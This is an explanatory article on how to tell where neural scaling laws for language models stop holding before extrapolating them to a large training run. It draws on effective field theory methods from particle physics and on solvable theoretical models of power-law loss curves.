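# Detecting where neural scaling laws stop holding before extrapolating them

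## Neural scaling laws and what it means for one to break down

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap training runs and use it to predict the result of a much larger one. The prediction matters because a developer can usually afford to train the largest model only once, and must choose its size and the amount of training data beforehand. If the relation between resources and performance changes between the small runs and the large one, the prediction fails, and the developer discovers this only after paying for the large run.

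### Loss, scale and the power law

The usual measure of performance is the loss, and lower is better. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(-2), or about 13.5 percent, for the right token.

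Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For standard language models, C = 6ND is a good approximation. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six.

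A power law is a relation of the form y = b x^(-c). Taking logarithms gives log y = log b − c log x, so a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the exponent c sets how steeply the line falls. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss of language models follows power laws, with an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters only multiplies the loss by 2^(-0.076), or about 0.95. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no visible bend at the upper end.

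A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it heads towards a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a constant in it, which has since become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models, but their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

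### Extrapolating by a factor of 1,000

Suppose a developer has made three small runs, each ten times larger than the one before, and wants to predict the loss of a run 1,000 times larger than the last. The refitted formula gives the losses below if each run is compute-optimal, meaning that it splits its compute between N and D to minimize loss.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
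| 6 × 10^18 | 0.20 billion | 5.0 billion | 3.033 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 0.66 billion | 15 billion | 2.624 |
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.1 billion | 47 billion | 2.352 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | to be predicted |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.409 and the second by 0.272, about two-thirds as much. Subtracting neighbouring losses cancels the unknown floor, and *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) starts its fits the same way. If each further tenfold increase brings two-thirds of the previous gain, the next three lower the loss by about 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08, and the large run ends with a loss of 1.97.

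The developer must also choose N and D for that run. Minimising the standard formula for a fixed C shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.51 with the refitted constants, so parameters and tokens should grow almost equally fast. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended C^0.73. Starting from the third run in the table, an exponent of 0.51 gives the 74-billion-parameter model in the last row, while 0.73 gives a model with about 330 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. According to the refitted formula, the second model would reach a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.97. This small difference matters because a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens would reach 2.00 with less than half the compute.

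DeepMind faced nearly the same choice between a larger model and more training data. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

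### Breakdown scale and local slope

The breakdown scale of a law is the scale beyond which its predictions are wrong by more than its stated error, so a law without a stated error has no breakdown scale. The choice of error matters more than it seems to. At the end of the worked example, a 1 percent error in the loss corresponds to nearly a factor of two in compute, because most of the remaining loss is the floor.

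Some scaling laws have accurately predicted the results of much larger runs. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one member of an open suite of language models, reports a forecast registered in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of its final loss. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, then trained five larger models, the largest with more than 100 times that compute, and all five fell on the fitted curves. Scaling laws therefore don't always break down when extrapolated by a factor of a few hundred in compute, and any proposed warning sign must not give a false alarm in cases like these.

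The local slope is the slope of the log-log curve at one scale. It is constant for a pure power law, so drift is the most obvious thing to look for, but a loss floor also makes the slope drift when the scaling law still holds. The formula that generated the runs in the table holds exactly, yet the loss falls with a slope of 0.063 between the first two runs and 0.048 between the second and third. Subtracting the floor of 1.8172 from every loss gives a slope of 0.178 throughout, but the developer usually has to estimate the floor from the small runs themselves.

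### Four ways a law can fail

The curve can level off at a floor, so that the local slope goes to zero. This is a failure only if the law had no floor or had one that was too low. Unpredictability in the data can create a floor, but so can anything the developer holds fixed, such as model size. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early survey of scaling in four fields, describes speech-recognition models that stopped improving as the training set grew. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. Similarly, in the standard formula, the loss of a model with 2.1 billion parameters never falls below about 2.09, however much text it is trained on.

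The exponent can also change, so that the loss keeps falling but at a different rate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that a single power law missed the curvature at both ends of its data. A broken power law, which gives each regime its own exponent, fitted better, with an exponent of about 0.21 in the steep early regime and 0.03 in the later one. Ten times more compute removes 38 percent of the corresponding part of the loss at an exponent of 0.21, but only 7 percent at 0.03. The estimated floor was 1.042 with the single law and 0.106 with the broken one. The same points can thus look like a curve nearing its floor or like one that has moved to a smaller exponent and still has far to fall.

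The curve can also reverse, so that more scale makes the result worse. For example, a large model that sees a small dataset many times can overfit, learning chance features of the training examples and losing accuracy on new ones. The standard formula cannot represent this, because both of its variable terms only shrink as N and D grow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement formula and tests it on runs that repeat their data, from small image classifiers to language models trained on children's stories. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also list reversals in task scores, including tasks on which larger models do worse and others where the trend is U-shaped.

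The last type of breakdown is the jump, a long flat stretch followed by sudden improvement. A standard laboratory example is the sparse parity task, in which a network sees a string of, say, 40 bits and must report whether the number of ones among 4 hidden positions is odd or even. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps. Anyone who extrapolated a line through those steps would predict that the network never learns. The paper's more flexible formula extrapolates the curve accurately, but each data point is an average of more than 100 repeated runs, which no developer could afford for a large language model. Jumps in language models' task scores are called emergent abilities, and researchers dispute whether they are real.

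### Intrinsic and procedural breaks

A bend in a scaling curve can be intrinsic or procedural. An intrinsic break comes from the data, the task or the limits of the model class, and it remains no matter how well the developer trains the models. A procedural break comes from how the developer trained the models or counted the compute used, and better tuning or accounting removes it.

The disagreement over how to split compute turned out to be largely procedural. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the method of Kaplan and colleagues and found that the best N grew with an exponent of 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. (Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it to 0.73.) They then repaired the method one step at a time:

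- Counting the compute of the model's last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Leaving it out understates the cost by roughly 10 percent for the larger models but by as much as 90 percent for the smallest.
- Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. The original warmup was so long that small models spent most of their useful training inside it.
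- Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected to be the main cause, lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning batch size, learning rate and one further optimiser setting for each model size brought it to about 0.50 to 0.52, close to the Chinchilla result. This step did not need the learning-rate decay at all.

These errors mostly affect the smallest runs. Porian and colleagues found that the shorter warmup and better tuning lowered the loss substantially at small scales but only marginally at large ones. Without these changes, the losses of the smallest runs are too high, so the fitted line is too steep and the forecast for the large run is too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues show how much tuning small runs need. Using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings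 at each scale, and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

A procedural break is a reason to retune and fit again, while an intrinsic break is a reason to distrust the forecast. Both can occur together. Zhao and Ren derive a correction that separates real drift in the best split of compute from the bias caused by leaving settings unchanged as models grow. On 245 Chinchilla runs, the correction lowered the exponent estimated from small pilot runs from 0.67 to 0.53.

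### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A scaling law can closely fit the runs already made and still fail at the forecast point, which lies well outside their range. In the worked example, the best straight line through the logarithms of the three raw losses comes within about 1.2 percent of each loss. Extended by a factor of 1,000, the line predicts a loss of 1.60, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

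Even with the right formula, a small fitting error does not guarantee an accurate extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a synthetic set of runs and looked for different constants in the same formula that fitted them almost equally well. Two fits, both within 1 percent of the best possible fitting error, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied for reaching a given loss at 300 times the fitted range. Because the example was constructed, it does not show how often such disagreements occur. Small runs can provide information about a distant break only if the break already affects them, as a gradual bend does but a sudden jump may not.

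Forecasters need to know which measurements, made before the large run, should lower their confidence in the prediction, and by how much. Confidence here means the probability that the breakdown scale lies above the planned run. An observation should multiply the odds of failure by the ratio of its frequency before failed extrapolations to its frequency before successful ones. If a certain bend preceded 60 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes, seeing it would triple the odds, raising a 10 percent chance of failure to 25 percent. A sign that is equally common before both should leave the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks on the plot. Physicists have long dealt with a similar problem in effective theories, which are accurate below some energy and leave out what happens above it.

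## How physicists estimate where an effective theory fails

An effective theory can leave out high-energy processes because a wave is insensitive to details much smaller than its wavelength, and in quantum mechanics a low-energy particle has a long wavelength. Lepage (1997), in *How to Renormalize the Schrödinger Equation*, gives the example of a small, intricate source of radiation. If the wavelength is much longer than the source, one or two point-like sources reproduce the radiation accurately, whatever the real source's internal structure.

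An effective theory becomes less accurate as the energy rises. Its errors depend on the expansion parameter, which is the energy of the process divided by the breakdown scale Λ, the energy at which the neglected physics becomes important. When this ratio is 0.1, each further correction is about ten times smaller than the last, so a few corrections are enough. When it is 1, the corrections stop shrinking and adding more doesn't help. Λ differs from the breakdown scale of a scaling law, because an effective theory's errors can exceed a stated limit well before the energy reaches Λ.

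Particle physicists measure masses and momenta in units of energy, usually MeV or GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). A proton has a mass of 938 MeV. High energies correspond to short distances.

### The energy at which a theory contradicts itself

The weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described this force as an interaction of four particles at a single point, with its strength set by one constant, G_F. In *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, Quigg and Shrock (2009) use Fermi's theory to show how physicists can use low-energy measurements to put a limit on the range in which a theory is valid. They consider a collision in which a muon neutrino and an electron turn into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and an electron neutrino.

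Quantum theory assigns the collision an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives a probability. Physicists split the amplitude into parts with different angular momentum. No part can be larger than 1, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 percent. For the part with zero angular momentum, Fermi's theory gives

a₀ = G_F s / (π√2)

where s is the square of the total collision energy. The amplitude therefore grows without limit. Setting a₀ = 1 and using the measured value of G_F, 1.17 × 10^(-5) GeV^(-2), gives a collision energy of about 620 GeV. Fermi's theory must be wrong above this energy.

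The calculation needs no high-energy data. Physicists obtain G_F from the decay of the muon, which releases only about 0.1 GeV, so the limit is thousands of times higher than the energy of the measurement. But the limit is only an upper bound on where the theory fails. Fermi's theory leaves out the W boson, which carries the weak force and has a mass of 80.4 GeV, nearly eight times below the limit. At a collision energy of 80.4 GeV, a₀ is only 0.017, too small to indicate a problem with the theory.

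Low-energy data cannot close this gap. In the modern theory, G_F equals √2 g²/(8M_W²), where M_W is the mass of the W and g is the strength of its coupling to other particles. A light W with a weak coupling and a heavy W with a strong coupling can give the same G_F, and therefore the same low-energy predictions. The ratio of the bound to the mass of the W is √(8π)/g, which is 7.7 for the measured g of about 0.65. If g were about 5, the mass of the W would equal the bound.

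Even 80.4 GeV is too high a limit for precise work. Including the W multiplies Fermi's amplitude by 1/(1 + q²/M_W²), where q is the momentum transferred between the colliding particles. At q = 80.4 GeV, the true amplitude is half of Fermi's. The two already differ by 1 percent at 8 GeV, so anyone who needed 1 percent accuracy would have had to stop there, almost 80 times below the bound.

The bound also depends on the criterion and the process. Quigg and Shrock use the least restrictive criterion. Limiting the real part of a₀ to 1/2 instead lowers the bound to about 440 GeV. For collisions between W and Z bosons in a theory with a very heavy Higgs boson, the same reasoning gives 1,740 GeV. It also shows that the weak force stays weak at all energies only if the Higgs has a mass below about 1,000 GeV. In 2009, Quigg and Shrock concluded that experiments would find either a Higgs boson or new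 strong interactions at energies not much above 1,000 GeV. The Higgs was discovered in 2012 with a mass of 125 GeV, again about one-eighth of the bound, in this case 1,000 GeV.

A contradiction of this kind proves that the theory fails, but it may appear only at an energy far above the one where the predictions go wrong.

### How the errors grow

Lepage looks for the breakdown by examining the theory's errors. To have data with a known answer, Lepage invented a hydrogen-like atom with the usual electric attraction and an extra force that acts only at short range. A computer program calculated the atom's energy levels and its phase shifts, which measure how far the atom displaces the wave of a passing particle. In the example's units, the particle's mass and the strength of the electric attraction are both 1. The extra force more than doubles the binding energy of the lowest level, from 0.5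 to 1.29.

The task was to reproduce these results without using the formula for the extra force, which Lepage never reveals to the reader. The method has three steps:

1. Keep the long-range attraction, which is known.
2. Choose a cutoff distance a and smooth out everything that happens at shorter distances, where the theory cannot be right anyway.
3. Add simple short-range terms with adjustable constants to make up for what the smoothing removed. General rules fix the form of these terms: the first is proportional to a², the next to a⁴, and so on.

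Lepage set a = 1 and adjusted two constants until the theory matched the phase shifts at energies of 10^(-10) and 10^(-5). Very low energies are best for this fit because the neglected terms affect the phase shifts least there. Lepage then plotted the error in the predicted phase shifts against energy for versions of the theory with zero, one and two short-range terms.

At low energies, each added term reduced the error and made the error curve steeper by one power of the energy. Above E = 1 the added terms hardly helped, because the particle's wavelength there is short enough to resolve the hidden force.

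A simplified example shows why the curves behave this way. Suppose the error is E with no added terms, E² with one and E³ with two. Each added term makes the error 100 times smaller at E = 0.01, but only halves it at E = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged at E = 1. On logarithmic axes, these errors are three straight lines with different slopes that meet at E = 1. Someone with data only up to E = 0.1 could extend the lines to estimate where they meet, and so where added terms would stop helping.

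However, a single crossing is not enough to locate the breakdown. In Lepage's plot of binding energies, the curves for one and two terms also cross near E = 0.1, well below the real breakdown, because the error of the one-term theory changes sign there.

The cutoff distance, a, provides a separate check. Reducing a from 10 to 3 and then to 1 lowered the errors at all but the highest energies, but reducing it below 1 brought no further improvement. Lepage inferred that the hidden force has a range of about 1. The fitted constants supported the same estimate. In the fit with one short-range term, that term's constant (divided by 4π) stayed near −3 for cutoffs of 1 or more and grew rapidly for smaller ones.

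The theory extrapolated accurately below its breakdown scale. With two constants tuned at energies no higher than 10^(-5), it predicted the binding energy of the second level, about 0.18, with an error of less than 1 percent.

Lepage agrees that this is curve fitting, in which more parameters always give a better match, but argues that the theory determines which parameters are worth adding and roughly how much each will help. For example, one could fit the data with two adjustable numbers by varying either the first constant and the cutoff distance, or the first two constants with the cutoff fixed. The theory shows in advance that the second method will work much better.

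Physicists cannot tell from the fitted theory what the hidden force looks like, because infinitely many forces have the same low-energy behaviour. The one-term and two-term short-range potentials look almost identical on a plot, and neither resembles the true potential, yet the two-term potential gives much more accurate predictions. Physicists can therefore locate where a theory breaks down without knowing the physics beyond that point.

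### Inferring the breakdown scale from successive corrections

Error plots require a correct answer to compare with. A more recent method uses only the sizes of the theory's own corrections. It writes the predicted quantity X as a series:

X = X_ref (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …), with Q = M/Λ

X_ref sets the overall size of X, and M is the energy, momentum or mass at which physicists evaluate it. They assume that the coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on are of order one, a property called naturalness. *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues, 2015) uses this assumption to assign probabilities to the truncation error, which is the error from dropping the remaining terms. It treats the coefficients as random draws from one distribution of unknown width. Physicists can then estimate the width from the coefficients they have already calculated, and use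 it to estimate how large the next one is likely to be.

The first four terms of a made-up series evaluated at M = 150 MeV are 1, 0.30, −0.06 and 0.024. The breakdown scale Λ is unknown, but any guess for it gives a value of Q, and dividing each term by the corresponding power of Q gives the coefficients.

| Guess for Λ | Q | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MeV | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
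| 500 MeV | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 MeV | 0.15 | 2.00 | −2.67 | 7.11 |

If Λ is 500 MeV, all three coefficients are close to one. If it were 1,000 MeV, they would grow with each order. If it were 250 MeV, they would shrink, because the third correction should then be about 0.6³, or 0.22, but it is only 0.024.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, quantifies the comparison. *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N* (Ekström, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the coefficients follow a bell curve centred on zero, with an uncertain width of around one. Under this assumption, the three corrections in the example favour 500 MeV over either of the other guesses by a factor of about 14. They favour it over 700 MeV by a factor of only 1.7, so considerable uncertainty remains.

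The same coefficients give an error bar. With Λ = 500 MeV, the four known terms add up to 1.264, and the next term is c₄ × 0.3⁴ = c₄ × 0.0081. The largest of the three calculated coefficients is 1.00. If c₄ comes from the same distribution, each of the four coefficients is equally likely to be the largest, so c₄ has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding the other three. The next term therefore has a 75 percent probability of lying within ±0.0081. For a 95 percent probability, the formula that Furnstahl and colleagues give for this case widens the range to ±0.014.

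At M = 300 MeV, the next term is 16 times larger, and the 75 percent error bar becomes ±0.13 on a prediction of 1.55, or about 8 percent. A user who could accept only a 1 percent error could use the series up to about 170 MeV, a third of Λ.

### Testing the error bars

These probabilities depend on an assumption about coefficients that nobody has calculated, so physicists need to check it. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018) checked it for neutron-proton collisions in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, using calculations at five successive orders. They calculated an error bar at one order and checked whether the next order's result fell inside it. A 68 percent error bar should contain the next result about 68 percent of the time.

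One test used the total cross section, which measures how likely the particles are to scatter, in a version of the theory with an assumed Λ of 600 MeV. Across 17 energies, the success rates matched the stated probabilities within the expected fluctuations. Inferring Λ from the corrections also gave about 600 MeV for cross sections, but higher values for quantities that depend on the particles' spins.

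The test also showed that the method failed for some versions of the theory. As with Lepage's atom, physicists have to smooth the theory's forces at short distances. When they smoothed over larger distances, the corrections alternated between large and small, so the error bars were too narrow at some orders and too wide at others. In the worst case, the inferred Λ was so low that Q was greater than 1 at the energies studied. This contradicts the method's assumption that successive corrections shrink, so the failure was visible in the method's own results.

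### The breakdown scale depends on the quantity

Ekström and colleagues applied the method to chiral perturbation theory, an effective theory of protons, neutrons and the light particles, called pions, that carry much of the force between them. Its expansion parameter is the pion mass divided by Λ. Real pions have a mass of about 139 MeV, but computer simulations of the strong force often use heavier ones. Physicists then extrapolate the results to the real mass, so they need to know the range over which the series holds.

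They studied the mass of the nucleon (the proton or neutron) and its axial coupling, which helps determine how fast neutrons decay. For the axial coupling, they used two published sets of the theory's constants. The table gives the most recent estimates of Λ, in MeV, after including terms up to the third and fourth powers of the pion mass.

| Quantity | Third order | Fourth order | 68% range at fourth order |
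|---|---|---|---|
| Axial coupling, constants 1 | 221 | 251 | 201–271 |
| Axial coupling, constants 2 | 211 | 211 | 181–231 |
| Nucleon mass | 511 | 491 | 401–551 |

Earlier studies of the same theory had inferred a breakdown scale of about 600 MeV for collisions between two nucleons, more than twice the value for the axial coupling. Ekström and colleagues attribute the lower value to the Delta resonance, an excited state of the nucleon that this version of the theory leaves out. The resonance lies only about 290 MeV above the nucleon and affects the axial coupling strongly, but it affects two-nucleon collisions much less.

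The difference greatly affects accuracy. At the real pion mass, the expansion parameter is 0.55 for the axial coupling with the first set of constants and 0.28 for the nucleon mass. If the next coefficient is 1, the first omitted term is about 5 percent of the leading term for the axial coupling and 0.2 percent for the mass. A user who checked the theory only on the nucleon mass would be far too confident about the axial coupling.

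These ranges understate the uncertainty because Ekström and colleagues treat the constants in the theory as exact. To avoid understating it further, they used only two widely separated pion masses. The corrections at neighbouring masses are closely related, so adding more masses provided little new information, but it still narrowed the ranges.

The estimated breakdown scale, Λ, can also vary between versions of a theory for the same quantity. In *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory*, Barlucchi, Gnech and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction that starts the Sun's main energy-producing chain. They used seven models of the force between nucleons, and the best-fitting Λ ranged from 450 to 800 MeV. An omitted fourth-order term would be ten times larger at the bottom of this range than at the top. They adopted an average of 550 MeV and still obtained the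 reaction rate at very low energy with an uncertainty of about 0.6 percent. A rough estimate of the breakdown scale can therefore be good enough when the theory will be used far below it.

### When the assumption of naturalness fails

An estimate based on naturalness can put a theory's breakdown at too low an energy, whereas a contradiction such as the one in Fermi's theory appears only at energies above the breakdown. Koberinski's *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* discusses two such estimates for the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics. One is based on the mass of the Higgs boson, which should be comparable to the energy at which the Standard Model breaks down if the coefficients are natural. The measured mass of 125 GeV then implies new physics below about 1,000 GeV, or below 1,000,000 GeV if one allows much less natural coefficients. For this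 reason, many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles, but it found none beyond the Higgs.

The second case is the energy of empty space, which should grow as the fourth power of the breakdown scale. The value inferred from the expansion of the universe is 60 to 120 orders of magnitude smaller than expected, depending on the breakdown scale assumed. Koberinski concludes that the successor to the Standard Model will probably not be an effective theory of the usual kind. Physicists more commonly give up naturalness and keep the rest of the method. Either way, the sizes of these two quantities were poor guides to where the Standard Model would fail.

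### What carries over to scaling laws

A scaling law can also contradict itself, but this again gives only an upper bound on the compute at which the law fails. The straight line fitted to the three losses in the previous section's worked example falls below the loss floor at about 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. Its error already exceeds 2 percent at about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly 40 times less compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction that does not require a known floor, because two of their fitted laws cross.

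Before a large training run, developers can try a test based on Lepage's plots. They fit the law to their smaller runs, predict the larger ones they have already completed, and see how the error grows as they extrapolate further. They can also check whether the fitted constants change when they include different runs. A rapid change would be a reason for caution, as it was for Lepage's short-range constant, although in a scaling law it could also come from poorly tuned small runs.

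The main obstacle is that a fitted scaling law usually has neither a known expansion parameter nor a rule for the size of the next term. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponents α and β come from the data, and no accepted theory determines whether the next term should be another power of N, a logarithm or a combination of N and D. The Bayesian method works by comparing the sizes of successive corrections, but the formula has only one term for each resource. A developer can add a term and see whether the fit improves, but cannot predict how much it should improve if the law is sound.

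The terms omitted from an effective theory grow with energy, so the theory becomes less accurate as physicists extrapolate upwards. In a scaling law, by contrast, the most obvious omitted term, such as one proportional to 1/N^(2α), shrinks faster than the term already present. If it were the only one missing, the law would become more accurate with scale. For the law to fail at large scale, it must omit a term that shrinks more slowly than the existing terms, or that grows. Such a term may be too small to measure in the small runs.

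Forecasters can use some of the physicists' checks without an expansion parameter. They can collect past extrapolations with stated error bars and count how often the results fell inside, much as Melendez and colleagues checked the error bars at each order against the result at the next. They should give closely related measurements, such as losses from neighbouring points in one training run, much less weight than independent ones. They should estimate a separate breakdown scale for each quantity they want to predict, since a law that holds for the average loss may fail for a particular task.

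Finding the missing expansion parameter requires a theory of why the loss follows a power law. For some simplified models of neural networks, researchers can calculate the exponent and the point where the power law ends.

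## Theoretical models that predict where a power law ends

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) construct a learning problem simple enough to solve analytically. They derive the power law that the loss follows, and they choose the number M at which it ends. The law holds while N/M and T/M are both small, where N is the number of model parameters and T is the number of training examples. These ratios play a similar role to the expansion parameter of an effective theory.

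### A learning problem with a known end

Each example in the artificial dataset consists of M random numbers, called latent features. When the features are ranked from highest to lowest variance, the kth has a variance proportional to k^(-(1+α)). With α = 1, the tenth feature has a hundredth of the variance of the first. The correct answer for each example is a weighted sum of all M features, so features far down the ranking still affect it, but only slightly.

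The model receives N random mixtures of the latent features and learns one weight for each, so N is also its number of parameters. The loss is the average squared error on new examples. Maloney and colleagues calculate the best weights exactly instead of training step by step, so model size and data can limit the result, but compute cannot.

The power law comes from the features that the model misses. With N mixtures it can recover roughly the N features with the largest variance. The variances of the rest add up to something proportional to N^(-α), as long as N is far below M. The training set imposes a similar limit, because T examples can determine at most T weights. The two limits combine into a formula that closely matched simulations in which the model was protected against overfitting:

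L = L₀ [(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

L₀ is a constant. When N and T are both far below M, the last term is negligible and the smaller of N and T controls the loss.

Once N exceeds M, adding more mixtures doesn't help, because M of them already contain all the information about the latent features. For example, M replaces N in the formula for the part of the loss that comes from random errors in the training answers. With M = 1,000 and T = 10,000, this part is the same whether N is 2,000 or 2 million.

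If the training answers contain no errors, the loss drops to zero once N and T both exceed M. In a simulation with M = 1,000 and a larger N, the loss followed the power law as the training set grew, then fell rapidly to zero at 1,000 examples. If the answers do contain errors, the model needs more examples to average them out, and beyond M the loss falls as 1/T whatever α was. This is slower than before if α was above 1 and faster if it was below 1, as it is in the laws fitted to language models. Maloney and colleagues caution that the 1/T rule requires the errors in different examples to be independent, which may not be true for models that learn to predict text.

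### Why the fitted curve gives no warning

A loss of zero in this problem corresponds to the loss floor of a language model. A toy case, made up here as an illustration, shows what the approach to M would look like to a developer. Suppose that data is unlimited, that a model of size N has learned features 1 to N perfectly, and that each unlearned feature k adds k^(-(1+a)) to the loss. Adding up the features from N to M gives approximately

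L = E + (N^(-a) − M^(-a))/a

where E is the true floor. M^(-a)/a does not depend on N, so this is exactly a power law plus a constant. A fit with a free floor returns the right exponent and matches every run below M, but its floor is too low by M^(-a)/a.

The table uses a = 0.25, M = 10^8 and E = 2. The fitted floor is 1.96.

| N | Actual loss | Fitted law | Actual loss minus true floor |
|---|---|---|---|
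| 10^4 | 2.360 | 2.360 | 0.360 |
| 10^5 | 2.185 | 2.185 | 0.185 |
| 10^6 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 0.086 |
| 10^7 | 2.031 | 2.031 | 0.031 |
| 10^8 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 10^9 | 2.000 | 1.982 | 0 |
| 10^10 | 2.000 | 1.973 | 0 |

Even the most careful fit to the first four rows would not reveal where the power law ends. If the stated error is 1 percent, the breakdown scale is 1.6 × 10^9, or 16 times M.

A developer who knew from another source that the floor was 2.00 would see the problem, because the fit gives 1.96. Subtracting the true floor also reveals the approach to M, because the slope between successive runs then steepens from 0.29 to 0.33 to 0.44 instead of staying constant. The gap between the two floors also gives M, which is (a × gap)^(-1/a), or (0.25 × 0.04)^(-4) = 10^8.

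However, the inferred M is very sensitive to errors in the independent floor. An error of 0.01 can put M as low as 4 × 10^7 or as high as 3 × 10^8, depending on its direction. If the independent floor is too low by 0.04, the gap disappears and the developer gets no warning. An independent floor is also hard to obtain for natural text. A trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on the floor, but the developer needs evidence that the floor is higher than the fitted one. For artificial text generated from known probabilities, the developer can calculate the floor exactly.

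Maloney and colleagues suggested fitting their formula to larger language models to measure M. In their comparison, the version without M diverged from the simulations as N approached M, while the version with M continued to fit. But neither version had an adjustable floor, which would absorb the term containing M if data were unlimited, as in the toy case.

Their more exact solution, for a model without protection against overfitting, contains a small extra term that grows as N/M. For α = 1, this term lowers the loss by only about 0.2 percent when N is a tenth of M, and by about 9 percent when N is half of M. A developer with extremely precise measurements might notice the difference, but only shortly before the power law ends.

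### Looking for M in the data

The variances of a dataset's features, ranked from largest to smallest, form its spectrum. The spectrum of the artificial data ends at M, so one could try to find M for real data by measuring its spectrum. Maloney and colleagues measured the spectra of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and of Wikipedia text in which GPT-2's embedding turned each token into 768 numbers. Both spectra followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude and then dropped steeply.

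The position of the drop depended on the measurement, though. It moved outwards with more examples or more of the numbers describing each example. Passing the photographs through a layer of random nonlinear units, of the kind found in neural networks, could move it beyond the 3,072 numbers in each photograph. The drop then stopped at the number of units or the number of examples, whichever was smaller.

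In the artificial data, the drop moves outwards as the number of examples T grows, stops at M, and then gets sharper as T grows further. A drop that stays in place when the developer adds both examples and features would therefore be good evidence that the power law really ends there. The developer needs more than M of each to see this, so a small sample cannot reveal a large M.

The power law in the spectrum can also extend past the point where the loss stops improving, so a long spectrum does not guarantee that a model can use all of it. In one experiment, Maloney and colleagues took 784 mixtures of latent features as the raw data and passed them through a wide layer of random nonlinear units. The power law in the spectrum extended well past 784, but the loss stopped improving at about 784 training examples. The mixtures lacked some of the information in the latent features, and the nonlinear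 units could not restore it. With images of handwritten sevens and nines, which also have 784 pixels, the loss kept falling beyond 784 examples.

The intrinsic dimension of the data can also be measured. It describes how quickly the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as the dataset grows. In simulations it depended on α but not on M, so it can help predict the power law's exponent but not where the power law ends.

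Maloney and colleagues left it to experimenters to measure M for language. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) measures how fully the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, LLaMA and nGPT models use their width, but this doesn't determine M, because a network can use all of its width and still be far smaller than M.

### Four regimes and the transitions between them

A power law can also change before the data runs out of structure to learn, because a different resource becomes the limit. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four regimes.

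| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A much larger model | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, usually below 1 |
| Model size | A much larger dataset | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, usually below 1 |
| Data | A much smaller model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Model width | A much smaller dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |

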